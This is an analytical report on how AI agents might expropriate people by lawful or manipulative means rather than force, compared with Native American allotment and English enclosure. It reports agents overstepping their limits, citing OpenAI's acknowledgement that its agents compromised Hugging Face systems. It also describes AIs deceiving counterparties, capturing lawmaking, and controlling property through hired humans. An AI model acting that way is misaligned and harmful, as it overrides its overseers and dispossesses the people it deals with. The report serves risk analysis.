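# Expropriation of humans through legal, contractual and manipulative means instead of force

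## What it means to take property without force

Expropriation means depriving an owner of property without fair value in return or without real consent, whether or not the law allows it. Expropriation without force works through contract, deception, manipulation or a change of law, with no violence by the taker. Owners can lose property this way when they sign a contract whose terms they never understood, believe a seller's lie, buy an investment they cannot judge, or become subject to a new statute. People have long done this to each other. It has become a question about AI because of AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps and can act in the world, for example by sending messages, trading or signing agreements.

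Writing on the dangers of AI has mostly described a more abrupt seizure of resources. *The problem* (2025), an essay first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would want resources for almost any goal and could win an open conflict over them. One well-known reply draws on comparative advantage, the result in economics that even a party who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. *The problem* points out that this result stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it than by trading.

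The debate that followed produced a sharper claim, which assumes, as the optimists do, that courts and markets work. It holds that agents much smarter than today's firms, driven by market incentives and with no built-in goodwill towards people, could dispossess most of humanity without breaking the accepted rules. They would use small print, manipulative advertising, lobbying and regulatory capture, which means control of lawmakers or regulators by the interests they are supposed to govern. Firms already do all of this and most people still own things, so the claim depends on what happens when the user of these tools becomes far more skilled than the people on the other side. Some participants expected AI agents to uphold property rights because the agents would need those rights to protect themselves from one another. Others pointed to English enclosure, the conversion of common land into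 private farms, but disagreed on whether it was a precedent.

### Fair sales, lopsided bargains and dilution

Selling a house at a fair price is not a taking, because the owner gets its worth in money, even if she later regrets the sale or house prices in the neighbourhood rise. Fair value is roughly what an informed buyer would pay an informed seller when neither is desperate. Gifts are not takings either, since nobody deprives the giver of anything. A compulsory purchase is a taking even at the full market price, because the owner never agreed to it.

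The awkward cases lie in between. If an owner values a painting at 100 and a collector values it at 200, any price between those figures leaves both better off. At 105, the collector keeps 95 of the 100 units of gain. If the owner accepted that price only because she did not know that other collectors would have paid 180, she has made a lopsided contract, which gives one side nearly all the gain because the other side knows less, bargains worse or has no good alternative. She consented and is 5 better off than if she had kept the painting, but she got 75 less than an informed seller would have. That shortfall makes the sale a mild case of expropriation, although a low price alone seldom undoes a contract. A critic can fairly object that a deal which benefits both sides takes nothing from anybody. The objection weakens as the pattern repeats, since someone who gets 105 for every asset with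 a market price of 180 ends up with less than three fifths of their market value.

In dilution, people keep what they own, but its share of a growing economy shrinks. Dilution is easier to mistake for a taking because it can leave people with very little power. A family that owns 100 in an economy of 1,000 holds a tenth of the economy. If its property doubles while the economy grows tenfold, the family is twice as rich but holds only a fiftieth.

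The landed aristocracy went through this during the Industrial Revolution. At the start it held most of the capital, which was land, and much of the political power. Within a century or two it held only a minor place, and in many countries the change was peaceful. Growth came from factories, canals and railways instead of farmland, and much of it came from new firms, so even a landowner who wanted a stake in the whole economy could not easily have bought one. Landowners also lost out because they knew less about industry than about farming. A landlord knew fairly exactly what a field would yield and could set a farmer's rent to take nearly all of the surplus. He did not know what a mill would earn on the same site, so the mill owner paid close to the ordinary market rent and kept the rest of the surplus.

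Small losses of this sort compound. If existing owners capture a fraction c of all value in each economic generation and newcomers capture the rest, the original owners' share after n generations is cⁿ. That share takes about 69 generations to halve if c is 0.99, but falls below a thousandth after ten if c is 0.5. The formula is crude because old owners can buy into some of the new firms, but it suggests why people who owned all the capital at the start of an AI economy could end up with a small fraction of it without anyone robbing them.

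Where the change was peaceful, nobody robbed the aristocrats. Landlords kept their land and collected the rents they had agreed to, and many of their descendants probably live more comfortably than they did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for AI. In relative disempowerment, humans keep considerable wealth but lose influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Even absolute disempowerment could happen through sales at market prices, so it could be a disaster without anyone's property being taken. Dilution also makes property easier to take. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and owners whose share has shrunk have less to spend on resisting.

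### Four means

One-sided contracts often rely on small print. The law firm Dickinson Wright gives a current example in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Under a large AI provider's updated commercial terms, the business customer is "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. Signing costs the customer nothing at first, but the customer bears the loss if something goes wrong later, and a small customer can hardly negotiate the clause away.

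In a deceptive deal, the victim accepts because of a false statement or a concealed fact, as when a dealer winds back a car's odometer and sells the car as nearly new. This is fraud, so the claim about agents that follow the rules does not apply to it. It still belongs on the list because a rule against lying deters only liars who expect to be found out.

Sellers can use complex financial products to take people's money without lying to them. Suppose a bank sells a retired couple a note whose payout depends on the worst performer of three share indices, and gives them a prospectus that states every term correctly. The bank has a model for pricing the note, and the couple doesn't. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Disclosure does little to fix it here, because the couple could read every page and still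 have no idea what the note is worth.

A change in the law can take property from people who never made a deal. If shops persuaded a legislature to let them cancel gift cards after a year, everyone with an older card would lose money on the day the law took effect. People usually seek such changes by lobbying, but an AI agent might be able to draft the law itself. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that a municipal government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates has indicated plans to do so nationally. An agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could write them in its own favour. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts more lenient cryptocurrency regulation to make its own online transactions easier.

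Manipulation can assist any of the four. It means steering someone's choice by exploiting weaknesses in judgement or emotion instead of giving reasons. A sales pitch that plays on loneliness may help sell the doctored car or the note, and a campaign that plays on fear may help pass the statute.

### Who the taker could be

An AI agent ordinarily acts for a principal, a person or organisation that ends up with whatever the agent extracts. Nobody has to intend any harm. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial information, all its laws and regulations, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier guessed that the AI would find new ways around the rules, some beyond human comprehension, so people would never realise what was happening.

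An AI with aims of its own would acquire things for a purpose that no human chose. Most writing on AI takeover is about this kind of AI, which is more speculative than an AI working for a firm. The distinction is less clear in real agents, though. Dickinson Wright cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed this to the models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. People had set the goal but had not chosen the method. An agent told to raise revenue could similarly end up misleading customers without having any hidden aim of its own.

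### Control without ownership

When an AI serves a firm, the firm owns the proceeds. An AI with its own aims has more trouble keeping what it takes, because in the United States it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. According to Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, AI systems can manage assets but cannot own them, and the law must attribute everything they do to a human or a company.

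Several states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, plants or the weather. Tennessee's act, which became law in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the state code's definition of "person", according to a summary on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such measures, counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Ohio's own bill deals directly with property. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis, it would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, and from serving as a company's director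 or manager.

An AI agent can control property without legally owning it. An agentic wallet, for example, is software that lets an agent hold and spend digital money that legally belongs to someone else. When the agent needs a legal person, it may be able to hire one: Kolt points to platforms such as Rent-A-Human, where AI agents can engage people to act for them. Someone who signs on an agent's behalf, or a director who follows an agent's advice without question, could hold property that the agent in effect directs. But if that person takes the money, the agent cannot sue to recover it, and if a court freezes the account, the agent has no right of its own to assert. An AI with its own aims would therefore depend on cooperative humans, or on secrecy, far more than an AI working for a firm.

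An AI agent can make legally binding deals even though it lacks legal personality. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that UETA is part of the legal framework for such deals, along with federal law and the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

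Such a contract generally binds whoever deployed the software. The word "agent" can cause confusion because it has an older legal meaning, a person who acts for another with the consent of both and under the other's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, insist that AI agents are fundamentally software and that applying the law of human agents to them directly is a poor way to manage them. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reports a similar view from Deborah DeMott, who prepared the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law. DeMott considers the AI an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and thinks its ability to operate independently makes no legal difference. Desai and Riedl give the example of Air Canada, which had to answer for a price that its customer-service software promised and the airline did not want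 to offer.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar position in a dispute over access to computers rather than contracts. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop on a user's instructions. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court, on the record before it, treated the user rather than Perplexity as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court did not give AI agents broad immunity.

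Attribution gives a victim someone to sue when a firm's agent cheats, but it also binds people to bad deals their own agents make. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again, and retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a UETA provision for reversing certain automated transactions, which broadly covers errors that the system gave the user no chance to prevent or correct. But a poor price that an agent accepted as quoted would hardly count as such an error.

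### Three questions for comparing cases

A land statute, a bundle of securities and a sales chatbot have little in common on the surface. Three questions make them comparable.

The taker's costs include lawyers, lobbyists, computing power, time, any payment to the owner, and the risk of punishment. If a taking brings in V, costs C to carry out, and exposes the taker to a loss L with probability p, the expected profit is V − C − pL. Even when C is small, the expected profit can be negative if p or L is large.

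Detectability is the chance that the victim or an enforcer recognises a taking in time to respond, and it largely determines p. A taking can be public and still be hard to detect in time, because an owner may not learn of the statute behind it until the deadline for objections has passed. A lie may stay hidden for years and then be exposed in an afternoon when two customers compare their emails.

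The value destroyed by a taking is the owner's loss minus what the taker receives, before counting the taker's expenses. If the owner loses 100 and the taker gains 100, nothing is destroyed, and the wrong lies in who ends up with the property. If land worth 100 to the family that farms it passes to a speculator who can get only 60 out of it, 40 is destroyed. The amount matters because one reason to expect restraint from powerful agents is that fighting tends to destroy what they are fighting over. A taking that destroys nothing gives the taker no such reason to hold back, even though it leaves the owner just as poor.

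## The allotment of Native American land, 1887 to 1934

In 1887, Native American tribes held about 138 million acres of reservation land, an area roughly the size of France. By 1934 they held about 48 million. Little of this loss came from fighting, which had nearly ended by 1890. Congress passed a law that divided the reservations into private plots and opened the leftover land to settlers, and later laws allowed the plots to be sold and taxed. These laws also made possible many one-sided contracts and deceptive deals.

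### How the Dawes Act worked

Before 1887, a tribe generally held its reservation in common, so no single member could sell any of it. The General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, replaced this with individual ownership. According to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, many supporters hoped private plots would protect Native Americans from losing more land, while many others backed the law because they expected it to speed up the loss.

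The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the allotment of lands in severalty to Indians* let the President order officials to survey a reservation and divide it into separate property ("in severalty") whenever he judged the land good for farming or grazing. He did not need the tribe's agreement. Each head of a family received 160 acres, each single adult or orphaned child 80, and each other child 40, with twice as much where the land was fit only for grazing. Families picked their own plots, but a government agent could pick for anyone who had not chosen after four years.

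For the next 25 years the government held the title in trust for the owner, and any sale or contract involving the plot was void. This was a restraint on alienation, a rule that stops an owner from selling or pledging property. After the 25 years, the owner got full title, could sell to anyone, and owed property tax like any other landowner.

The land left over after the division became "surplus". Suppose 200 families, each with two parents and three children, lived on a reservation of 300,000 acres. Each family would get 160 acres plus 40 per child, or 280 acres, for a total of 56,000. The other 244,000 acres, more than four fifths of the reservation, would be surplus.

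The government could then negotiate to buy the surplus for settlers. The law required the tribe's consent and just terms, but the government was the only buyer. It held the payment in the Treasury at 3 percent interest, and Congress decided when to spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization". From about 1890, instead of buying the surplus, the government adopted a plan to open it to settlers as a trustee and credit the tribe only as parcels sold, so it no longer risked its own money. In 1903 the Supreme Court removed most of what was left of the consent requirement by holding in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override a treaty and dispose of tribal land without the tribe's agreement.

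### Early titles under the Burke Act

The first trust periods could not have ended before 1912, but in May 1906 Congress passed the Burke Act, which let the government end them early. According to the wording printed that June in the Weekly Chemawa American (1906), an Oregon newspaper, the Secretary of the Interior could give full title at any time to any owner he considered "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". This ended all restrictions on selling, mortgaging or taxing the land. Creditors could then take the land for debts the owner ran up after getting the title, but not for earlier ones.

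An encyclopedia entry, *Burke Act*, describes commissions around the country that ruled on owners' competence. Officials tended to start with people of partly European ancestry, though ancestry is a poor test of whether someone can judge a mortgage. In June 1906, Congress lifted every restriction from land held by adults of mixed ancestry at the White Earth Reservation in Minnesota, without requiring any review of their competence.

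Many owners wanted full title. In one reporting period that began in July 1908, the government approved 1,166 of the 1,934 people who applied, covering about 133,000 acres. But the Burke Act did not require an application, so the government could force titles on owners who had never asked for them.

Another reference article, *Burke Act*, reports that officials sometimes declared people competent without telling them, or without telling them that the status of their land had changed. Suppose an official issues a full title to a woman with an 80-acre plot but doesn't tell her that the land can now be taxed. The county starts to charge property tax, she doesn't pay because she doesn't know she owes it, and eventually the county sells the plot to recover the arrears. A dealer who follows the title records might get to her before then and offer her fifty dollars to sign a paper that transfers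 the plot to him.

Owners who knew about their titles could also lose the land, for instance by mortgaging it to buy equipment and then having a bad harvest. Papers Past's *INDIANS IN AMERICA*, a 1934 newspaper report, describes owners selling their land "for a song" or losing it to "some sharp dealer". Land could also leave the family when an owner died while it was still held in trust. The Secretary of the Interior decided who the heirs were, his findings were final, and he could sell the plot and pay them the proceeds.

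### Where the 90 million acres went

The usual total for the land lost is fairly accurate. *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*, by Butler and Gutmann, gives 136.4 million acres for 1887 and 49.4 million for 1934, a loss of 87 million acres, or 64 percent. Their series leaves out individual plots for most of the 1920s, so the total appears to halve between 1920 and 1921, when only the bookkeeping had changed. In 1934, *Time* reported a bigger fall, from 157 million acres to 47 million over half a century. Its starting figure is close to the 155.6 million that Butler and Gutmann give for 1881, so the fall it reported probably includes nearly 20 million acres that tribes lost before the Dawes Act.

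Acreage understates the damage, because the best land tended to be lost first. On many reservations, officials classed the most productive land as surplus. According to Papers Past's 1934 report, 20 million of the remaining 47 million acres were desert or semi-desert.

Surplus land accounts for about two thirds of the loss. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts it at 60 million acres, which tribes either ceded outright or sold to the government for homesteaders and corporations. The timing supports a figure of that size. By 1900, when the trust still barred nearly every individual owner from selling, Native landholdings had already fallen to 84.6 million acres. So roughly 52 million of the 87 million acres were lost in the first thirteen years, and almost all of that land had never been allotted to individuals.

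That leaves between 26 and 30 million acres that owners lost plot by plot. As a rough check, *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, another encyclopedia entry, reports that the government allotted about 41 million acres, and Butler and Gutmann show 17.6 million still in trust in 1939. More than 23 million acres had therefore left the trust, though some owners will have kept their land afterwards. Dividing these losses between ordinary sales, tax forfeiture and fraud is guesswork, partly because one plot could belong under all three, as when an owner sold cheaply to a dishonest dealer to clear a tax debt.

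### What the ban on sale preserved, and what it cost

While it lasted, the trust protected individual owners' plots from loss far better than the consent requirement protected the tribes' surplus land. Figures from the years after allotment also suggest that restrictions on sale protected land. The Indian Reorganization Act of June 1934 ended the division of tribal land, which Salem Press describes as a reversal of the whole aim of federal policy. Butler and Gutmann record 54.8 million acres of Native American land in 1939 and 55.4 million in 1970. Over that period, the area held in individual trust plots continued to fall, from 17.6 to 10.7 million acres, but tribal land, which no member could sell alone, grew from 35.4 to 39.6 million.

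This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The reformers of 1934 also wanted to buy new land for people who had none, and a plot that leaves the trust is no longer counted in the table, even if the same family still farms it. Comparing trust plots with fully owned ones side by side is also flawed, because officials chose which owners to release from the trust, so the two groups differed from the start.

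The ban also harmed the people it protected. Banks will not lend against land they can't take if the borrower defaults, so a farmer whose land was in trust had trouble borrowing for a plough or a barn. Leases needed federal approval. Inheritance made things worse with every generation. If an owner and each heir after her had four children, 64 people would share one 160-acre plot after three generations, each with the equivalent of two and a half acres. They could not simply sell the plot and divide the money. Around 1910 the government had some 1,500 inheritance cases waiting for a decision.

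Owners also depended on the agency that managed the trust. The economist Terry Anderson argued in a 1995 book that its officials had an incentive to prolong problems, since solving them could end the agency's reason to exist. Birzer (2017) reviews the argument with approval in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*. Native American farming declined during the allotment years, according to Perlego, although one stated goal of the law was to encourage it. The trust was not the only cause of the decline, since Native Americans were also losing a lot of good land at the time.

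Whether trust protection left an owner better off depended on how likely the owner was to lose the land without it. Suppose a plot is worth 100 to its owner with full title and 60 in trust. An owner who is sure of keeping the land should want full title, but one with more than a 40 percent chance of losing it for next to nothing is better off in trust. No single rule suits both, and an owner confident of keeping the land had good reason to resent the restriction.

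### Buying and fighting

The United States mostly paid for Native American land, even though it had an army. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked when settlers would buy land and when they would fight for it. As The American Conservative summarises their model, the choice depended on the relative costs of each. Better weapons favoured raiding, while clear tribal land rights favoured trading because a buyer knew whom to pay. Fighting destroys lives and property, so if both sides expect the same winner, both can gain from a bargain and should usually reach one.

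The threat of force lowers the price of land even when the land is sold without fighting. Suppose the land is worth V to either side, the settlers would win a war with probability q, and the war would cost the settlers s and the tribe t. The settlers expect qV − s from fighting, so they will pay up to (1 − q)V + s for the land instead. The tribe expects (1 − q)V − t from fighting, so it will accept anything above that. If V is 100, q is 0.8 and the war would cost each side 10, the settlers get the land for between 10 and 30 without fighting. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a theory of this kind on treaties and concluded that the government had used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

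A standing army changes the calculation because the people who want the land no longer pay for the war. Suppose the settlers put the tribe's chance of winning at 20 percent, while the tribe puts it at 35 and so refuses any offer below 25. Settlers who have to do their own fighting will pay up to 30, so there is room for a deal. If taxpayers cover the whole cost of the war, the settlers will pay at most 20, which is less than the tribe will accept, and they call for the army.

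Anderson and McChesney thought something like this had happened. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical article that draws on their paper, quotes their point that professional soldiers can gain from warfare even when the population loses. In their data, as reported in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Birzer reports a regression from Anderson's book in which the Mexican War of the 1840s added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

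The timing fits, but other things changed in the same decades. Settlement reached the Plains, where nomadic tribes often had no leader who could commit everyone to a treaty, as Anderson and McChesney recognised. Congress also voted in 1871 to ratify no more treaties, so the treaty count after that would have been zero no matter what anyone was willing to pay. The early period was also only relatively peaceful. The Hoover Institution describes the Indian wars as constant from 1768 to 1889.

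Kades's *The Dark Side of Efficiency* accepts much of the economics but argues that American officials mixed raid and trade rather than choosing between them, using whatever got the land most cheaply. In 1786 they implied that they would attack the Shawnees if the tribe refused their terms, although the Secretary of War later admitted that the country could not have sustained a war. They also bribed chiefs, and they bought southern Illinois from the Kaskaskias when the tribe numbered only about 30 people. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire tribal land, which kept rival buyers from bidding up the price.

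Kades describes the situation in 1887 better. The Dawes Act was neither a raid nor much of a trade. By then most tribes had little prospect of winning a war, and in the model above a seller who cannot win has to accept almost any price.

### Jefferson's purchases and Jackson's removals

Whether a stronger party benefits from taking everything is disputed, and two earlier presidents have become the test case. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up intensive farming, which would leave them with land to spare. In an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential members of the tribes "run in debt", because people who could not pay became willing to give up land instead (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*). In a longer extract, *Jefferson to Harrison*, he added that government trading houses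 would sell goods at cost, so the government would profit only in land.

In the 1830s, Andrew Jackson's administration took land that treaties had guaranteed to the Cherokees and other tribes, and sent the tribes to what is now Oklahoma.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks Jefferson's policy served American interests and Jackson's did not. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and were giving up land they no longer needed. Jackson broke the deal, on this account, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which worsened the later wars. Assadi uses the contrast to support his argument that AIs inside a shared property system would have reasons not to rob people.

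That last step is hard to establish. If the standing army explains the rise in battles after 1840, broken promises may explain less of it, and both causes predict more fighting at about the same time. A policy can also be bad for a country but benefit the people who push for it. Georgia's settlers got Cherokee land and did not pay most of the cost of wars on the Plains forty years later.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan raised a different objection, that Jefferson's plan also involved expropriation, though less of it. Assadi largely agreed. He called the plan a "semi-coerced sale" and said it was economically rational, without claiming that it was just. He also argued that the tribes might have ended up better off.

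They might have, compared with what Jackson did. But people don't really consent to a sale when they are threatened, or when they sell to clear debts that the buyer encouraged in order to get the land. Jefferson's purchases therefore count as expropriation even if the farming tools were useful. The concession matters for AI because it limits the reassurance we can draw from Assadi's argument. A rational taker that wants a working property system may still take nine tenths of what somebody owns, as long as it does so in an orderly way and leaves the rest alone.

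Filan also worried about instability, because one AI expropriating people could make it easier for others to do the same. Even if each of 100 independent AIs had only a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible but suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Jackson.

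### Cost, visibility and waste

Allotment cost the government little. Congress set aside $100,000 for the first surveys, to be repaid from the proceeds of the land it acquired from the tribes. Payments for land were larger. The Independent Institute cites about $800 million for all purchases from tribes up to the twentieth century, though most of these had nothing to do with allotment. Force had been more expensive. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, counts more than 1,500 army battles and skirmishes by the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. These wars had left the tribes unable to refuse the Dawes Act, so the money spent on them was part of its real cost. Giving land away could also save money. Murtazashvili notes that the government gave out 160-acre homesteads partly to settle the frontier and spend less on policing it.

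The government took surplus land openly. Congress published the law, and surveyors walked the boundaries. Knowing about it did little to help the tribes, because the government that took the land also made the law and ran the courts. The owner of an individual plot who learned of an unwanted title in time could at least pay the tax or refuse a bad offer, so officials' silence did the most harm in these cases. The policy lasted 47 years before Congress ended it.

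It is unclear how much value allotment destroyed. The land remained intact, and a settler with credit and machinery may have earned more from a field than its previous owners could, in which case the taking destroyed little or no market value. But market prices leave out much of what the owners lost, including hunting grounds and the ability to decide together how to use a whole reservation. Even with a generous allowance for those losses, allotment probably destroyed less value than a war over the same land would have, which is one reason it appealed to its supporters.

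The main weakness of this case as a guide to AI is the role of force. A tribe that refused to sell faced a government with an army, and both sides knew it, whereas a person can walk away from a bad contract offered by an AI agent, which has no army. Disease and the destruction of game had also weakened the tribes before many of the negotiations began, as Kades stresses. The tribes could sell only to the government, while an AI agent would normally have competitors. But the comparison may understate the risk from AI in one respect, because American officials had no great advantage in intelligence over the people they dealt with. The Shawnees understood that the officials were deceiving them, but people dealing with a much more capable AI might not realize that they were being deceived.

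## English enclosure by Act of Parliament

Unlike the Dawes Act, which took land from peoples the United States had fought for decades, the English enclosure Acts took land rights from Parliament's own subjects. They favoured those subjects' richer neighbours, though the procedure gave objectors several chances to speak. UK Parliament counts more than 5,200 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England. Most date from the 1760s and 1770s and from the wars with France between 1793 and 1815.

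### Common rights

In many villages before enclosure, a farmer's land lay in narrow strips scattered across two or three huge open fields. He owned the strips, but after the harvest his neighbours could graze their animals on them, as he could on theirs. Villagers also held common rights over the unploughed meadow, pasture, marsh and rough ground around the fields, meaning rights to take something from land they did not own outright. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) lists grazing, cutting gorse and bracken, digging stone, clay and sand, and cutting turf to burn. For a family with an acre or two, the right to graze a cow could matter more than the land they owned.

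Enclosure ended these rights and replaced the strips with compact private farms. Owners could always do this by agreement, and many did it piecemeal, but enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's consent unless Parliament passed an Act to enclose it.

### From petition to award

The landowners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting about it, and fixed the petition to the church door for three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament the draft with a list of every landowner in the parish, showing the value of each holding and whether its owner supported the bill, opposed it or was neutral.

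Parliament weighed these answers by the value of the land. It set no official threshold until 1836, when it settled on two thirds. Before that it usually wanted three quarters or four fifths, but it let some bills through with less. The average parish in Heldring and colleagues' land records had 41 landowners. If three of them held 76 percent of the value, they could meet a three-quarters rule against the wishes of the other 38. Ownership was sometimes about that concentrated. In Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire, three families held 63 percent of the parish after its enclosure.

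A committee of MPs, usually from the same county or the next one, checked the bill against Parliament's procedural rules and heard petitions from objectors. About a fifth of the bills failed. But fewer than one person in ten could vote, and about 85 percent of elections were uncontested, so objectors had little power over the MPs who judged their petitions. The historian William Tate found that members sometimes made a special effort to help parishes where they or their friends had estates, though he rejected the idea that they did so systematically.

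If the bill became law, a surveyor mapped the parish, and commissioners, usually three, held meetings where people came to prove their rights. The commissioners then divided up the land in an award, which they posted on the church door and had read aloud. Anyone who disagreed with their decisions could appeal to a court.

### How smallholders lost out lawfully

A small owner's refusal rarely changed the result, because Parliament measured consent by the value of the land each person owned. Labourers who used the common but owned no land did not appear on the list of owners for and against.

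The hearings favoured people with paperwork. An owner could easily prove title to a strip, but a villager whose family had always cut turf on the marsh relied on custom, and the commissioners had to work out from interviews who had used what. They did not compensate every right, but tithe owners, who collected a tenth of the parish's produce, often got extra land for giving up their tithes.

Even smallholders who received fair plots had to help pay for the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, new roads and fencing, in proportion to their holdings. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres immediately owed £240, almost five times the farm's annual income. Large owners could borrow against future higher rents, but small owners often couldn't and might have to sell to a neighbour who could. According to a Cato Institute summary of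 the research, the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that were not enclosed.

Historians now mostly agree that there was little corruption and that the commissioners were very careful to follow the law. E. P. Thompson knew that the procedure was legal but still called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", because property owners had written the rules. By this report's definition of expropriation, he was right about at least two groups. Owners who voted against enclosure lost their common rights without consenting, whatever they received in exchange, and people who had rights but could not prove them lost those rights and received nothing.

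### Harvests and holdings

A simple comparison of parishes with and without an Act will understate how much farming gained from enclosure. Many parishes that never used an Act had already enclosed much of their land piecemeal, so they had most of the benefit and little reason to petition Parliament.

Heldring and colleagues avoided this problem by using the committees. MPs from some parts of the country approved more bills than others. For each parish, the researchers calculated what share of petitions from its 350 nearest neighbours had succeeded. A parish was more likely to enclose if this share was high, and they argue that this had nothing to do with its own soil or farmers. Economists would call the neighbours' success rate an instrument. If the argument holds, differences in harvests that correlate with it must come from enclosure.

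Their sample had about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 enclosed by Act. They found that enclosure raised wheat yields around 1836 by 45 percent, or 57 percent if their estimate of 0.45 in natural logarithms is converted exactly. The usual margin of error on the logarithmic estimate runs from about 0.08 to 0.82, so the true gain could be modest or very large. Enclosure also increased land inequality. It added 0.22 to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone's land is worth the same and 1 when one person owns everything. The sample average was 0.74.

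Both results apply to parishes where the committee's leniency changed the decision, and these had more to gain than most. For the average parish, the researchers estimate that the effect on yields is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or around 10 or 11 percent. The main result holds when they drop the nearest 100 neighbours from the instrument, but shrinks towards zero when they drop more. This may only be because distant parishes had different MPs, but the instrument could also reflect local factors other than politics.

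A separate test used rents on charity-owned plots. After enclosure, rents rose by about 25 percent of the average, compared with plots that stayed open. If land accounts for 30 percent of national income, that implies a productivity gain of only about 7.5 percent. Productivity probably rose because a farmer with a compact field could plant turnips or adopt a better crop rotation without persuading the whole village, and because enclosed parishes had better roads.

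Other historians have found smaller gains. Robert Allen compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed parishes. The sample is odd, since the only clue to how Young chose the farmers is that he met them at the York races. In later work Allen put the gain in wheat yields at 1.9 percent, while Michael Turner put it at around 25 percent. If Allen is right, enclosure did little more than transfer income to landlords, who charged higher rents and took a bigger share of a harvest that had barely grown.

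Historians also dispute the losses. *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) examined ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and found that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure, so they could not have lost their independence through the loss of those rights. This weakens the traditional account in which enclosure turned cow-keeping labourers into wage earners. The finding doesn't apply to small owners, who did have common rights, and it leaves open how many labourers gathered fuel on the common without a right that a court would recognise.

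Karl Marx thought that enclosure drove the people it dispossessed into factories. Heldring and colleagues found partial support for this in the 1851 census. Enclosed parishes sent more of their migrants to the industrial north, mainly because many of those parishes were nearby, but these migrants were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

### Whether England was fine

In the debate over AI and property that followed *The problem*, one participant cited enclosure as a warning, arguing that the English elite enriched itself by impoverishing most of the country while the economy kept running well. Another replied that the example showed the opposite, because in the century after the main wave of Acts, England led the Industrial Revolution, food became more abundant, and living standards eventually rose for every class. This participant conceded that many people became worse off,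 especially during the decades when wages lagged behind growth, but said that any reform looks bad if you count only its losers. The first writer answered that the claim was that "we" wouldn't be fine, meaning the people who held something at the start, not that nobody ever would be.

Both can be right, because they measured different things. Suppose a village produces 1,000 a year, with 300 going to smallholders and 700 to large owners. After enclosure it produces 1,450, with 150 going to smallholders and 1,300 to large owners. The village is 45 percent richer, but the smallholders have lost half their income. The large owners could have paid them 150 a year in compensation and still gained 450, but the award did not oblige them to.

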